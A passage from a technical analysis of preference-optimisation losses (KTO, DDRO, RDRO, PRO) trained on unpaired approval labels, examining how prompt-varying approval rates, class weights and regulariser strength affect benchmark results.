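| MIX-14K: RDRO | 5.3 | 8.8 | 12.7 | 17.1 |

The gaps are larger on UF-G than on MIX-14K. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, RDRO leads KTO by 8.0 points on UF-G and 3.2 on MIX-14K. It leads DDRO by 1.7 points on UF-G but trails it by 0.2 on MIX-14K. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that having both a good and a bad response to each prompt makes the task easier for every method.

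Varying approval rates could also explain the pattern, since the share of thumbs-ups is exactly one half on every prompt in MIX-14K and probably varies by source in UF-G. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because splitting pairs both gives each prompt the two labels and fixes its approval rate. The datasets also contain different prompts. All three methods rely on a shared constant, so a gap between two of them doesn't measure how much the constant hurts performance.

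RDRO's scores are weak evidence that varying approval rates do only modest harm. They are about the same on both datasets, and slightly higher on UF-G for three of the four models. If varying rates seriously hurt RDRO's average performance, we might expect lower scores on UF-G. The evidence is weak because UF-G also has more labels, and its prompts may suit AlpacaEval better.

KTO does get worse on UF-G, but the reason may simply be that thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs had equal weights. Takahashi and colleagues used Hugging Face's implementation and don't mention class weights. Hugging Face's advice would give the thumbs-ups in UF-G a weight of about 1.6 to 2.1. With equal weights, KTO lowers the probability of any response with less than a 50% chance of approval, and the average chance in UF-G is 39%. MIX-14K needs no weights, so leaving them out would hurt KTO only on UF-G.

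Higuchi and Suzuki had earlier compared KTO, BCO and DDRO on UF-G, using three Pythia models and a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. DDRO matched or beat the other two on four of five benchmarks, but KTO was slightly ahead on AlpacaEval. Takahashi and colleagues, using newer Llama models and a different judge, found the opposite on AlpacaEval. The choice of base model and judge may therefore matter as much as the choice of loss. Higuchi and Suzuki's comparison did not test matching, because their formula for BCO includes only the shared shift.

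Takahashi and colleagues also report DPO's results on the original pairs behind MIX-14K. DPO scored higher than RDRO with the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model (12.4% against 8.8%) but lower with the 3-billion-parameter Llama model (10.1% against 12.7%). Although DPO needs no approval rate, this comparison doesn't test the assumption, because the split pairs used to train RDRO had a constant share of thumbs-ups.

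### A collapse that the chat scores understate

The same models took BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the scores were:

| | UF-G | MIX-14K |
|---|---|---|
| KTO | 0.190 | 0.668 |
| DDRO | 0.615 | 0.699 |
| RDRO | 0.701 | 0.694 |

The model trained with KTO on UF-G scored about two thirds as high on AlpacaEval as the one trained on MIX-14K, and less than a third as high on BIG-Bench Hard. A developer who tested only chat would have known that the model was weaker, but not that it had lost most of its ability to answer BIG-Bench Hard questions.

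The bias discussed here is one possible cause. In the simulated log, FLAN and question-answering prompts had the smallest shares of thumbs-ups, and they resemble BIG-Bench Hard more than casual chat does. If most of their logged answers had thumbs-downs, KTO may have taught the model to avoid short, direct answers in general. Missing class weights could also be the cause, as could a change in format that stops the scoring program from finding the answer. Formatting may partly explain the results of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, which was already poor before training and scored almost zero after training with every method.

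The scores don't distinguish between these causes. The researchers could separate them by retraining KTO on UF-G with the recommended class weights, then with matching as well, and scoring each model separately on the kinds of prompt that received few thumbs-ups.

### Changing α and getting the same score

Takahashi and colleagues acknowledge that approval rates may vary between prompts in both datasets. They defend using a constant α on the grounds that RDRO performs well anyway, its error bound is finite for any fixed α, and its win rates change little when they vary α. RDRO beat DDRO on UF-G at every value they tried, and the two stayed comparable on MIX-14K.

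This means a developer who has to pick a constant needn't pick it precisely. It doesn't show that a constant is good enough, because no run in the sweep uses α(x). Each run uses one α for every prompt, so moving from 0.39 to 0.6 brings the loss closer to the right rate on some prompts and further from it on others. The finite bound doesn't show that a constant is good enough either, since its proof requires the approval rate to be α on every prompt.

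The earlier example of an easy and a hard prompt, each with responses A and B, shows how little we can learn from an average. Suppose we keep the raw log, change only the constant in RDRO's loss, and calculate the new minimum as before.

| Constant in the loss | A on the easy prompt | A on the hard prompt | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.569 | 0.896 | 54.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.553 | 0.855 | 54.1% |
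| 0.7 | 0.534 | 0.761 | 53.0% |
| Full correction | 0.5625 | 0.75 | 53.1% |

Across the sweep, average approval changes by less than two points, while on the hard prompt the model goes from favouring A almost nine to one to favouring it about three to one. The fully corrected model ranks in the middle on average approval, and the constant that produces the largest error on the hard prompt ranks highest. This happens because A is the better response, so overshooting the target raises approval here. Average approval can therefore stay nearly flat across a sweep even when the bias is large, and choosing α by average approval could make the bias worse.

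The training setup gives another reason to expect similar results across values of α. At RDRO's first training step, changing α scales the whole update without changing its direction. Takahashi and colleagues trained with AdamW, which largely cancels this scaling because it divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. The choice of α can affect the direction only as the policy moves away from the reference. After one short pass at a low learning rate, models trained with different values of α may still be similar, whether or not any of those values is right.

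A single win rate can also hide a loss on a minority of prompts. Suppose a tenth of a benchmark's prompts concern hard topics, and the win rate falls from 15% to 5% on those prompts but rises by one point on the rest. The total then drops by only 0.1 points, which is less than the variation between training runs for most of the models in the table. UltraFeedback draws its prompts from named sources, so researchers could compare a constant α with the full correction on held-out prompts, separately for each source. A fair test would need to reweight the labels, since changing α to α(x) alone made the errors worse in the example.

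### One approval for every hundred disapprovals

*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) tested a much larger imbalance. Its method, PRO, is meant to keep probability from going to responses that nobody has rated, as can happen with DPO.

Guo and colleagues show that DPO's loss, averaged over all possible responses, has the same gradient as the sum of two simpler terms. The first raises or lowers the probability of each response according to how much people like it, and the second, a *regulariser*, keeps the implicit rewards of different responses close together. The regulariser uses no labels, so it can also cover unrated responses. There are too many unrated responses to list, so PRO treats them as one "hyper response" whose probability is one minus the total probability of the rated responses.

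With a single rated response, the hyper response has a probability of almost exactly 1 both before and after training. Its implicit reward is therefore about 0, and the regulariser pulls the rated response's reward towards 0 as well. Up to a constant, the loss on one label is

$$-s\,r_\theta + c\,\text{KL}\bigl(\tfrac12 \,\|\, \sigma(r_\theta)\bigr),$$

where $s$ is ½ for a thumbs-up and −½ for a thumbs-down, and the KL divergence compares two coins with those probabilities of heads. Guo and colleagues write α for the strength $c$, but it has nothing to do with an approval rate. Setting the slope to zero gives

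$$\sigma(r_\theta) = \tfrac12 + \frac{s}{c}.$$

A larger $c$ therefore stops the policy sooner. With the settings used, $c$ = 2.5 and β = 0.003, a thumbs-down can lower the log-probability of a response by 282 before the loss stops falling. For a response of 100 tokens, that would cut each token's probability to about 6% of its original value. With $c$ = 17.5, the limit is 38, and each token keeps about 68% of its original probability.

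To test PRO, researchers split the paired responses in the Anthropic-HH dataset into individually labeled ones and discarded 99% of either the approved or the disapproved responses. They reweighted the remaining labels so that both kinds had equal total weight, then trained a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters. The table gives PRO's win rates against the dataset's preferred responses, as judged by DeepSeek-V3.

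| Strength $c$ | 2.5 | 10 | 17.5 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of approvals kept | 5.6% | 35.2% | 57.2% | 52.0% |
| 1% of disapprovals kept | 48.9% | 50.6% | 47.8% | 47.9% |

When the training data contained few approvals, KTO had a win rate of 22.6%, and PRO at its default regulariser strength did worse. Both models repeated themselves and produced meaningless text. Raising β tenfold or a hundredfold didn't help, but a stronger regulariser raised PRO's win rate to 57.2%, above the 53.4% it achieved on the full dataset. Having few disapprovals did much less harm, even to KTO, which had a win rate of 48.3%.

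Training on single labels can therefore still work when approvals are rare. The best score is probably a little inflated, since it is the highest of four settings and KTO has no equivalent of $c$ to tune. The failure at the default strength is perhaps more relevant to real logs, where some topics may have few approvals. It shows that a large number of thumbs-downs can push a model too far even when the class weights are correct.

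But as in Ethayarajh and colleagues' test, discarding approvals lowered the expected odds of approval by the same factor on every prompt. This is an imbalance across the dataset rather than variation between prompts, so one pair of class weights can undo it.

PRO would still be biased if approval rates varied by prompt. In its general form, it subtracts a prompt's average feedback from the score of each response. With one label per prompt, the difference would always be zero, so the binary version has to use the label itself. After reweighting, it raises a response's probability if the response's approval rate is above the pooled rate and lowers it if the rate is below, as KTO with class weights does. The regulariser limits how far the probability moves but doesn't change the direction.

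Researchers could run a direct test on the same dataset by discarding 99% of the approvals on half of the topics and 99% of the disapprovals on the other half. The two labels would remain equally common overall, so class weights would change nothing, and any loss on the first half of the topics would have to come from the variation between prompts or from having fewer approvals there. Comparing the result with a class-weighted run that keeps 1% of approvals on every topic would help to separate these two causes.
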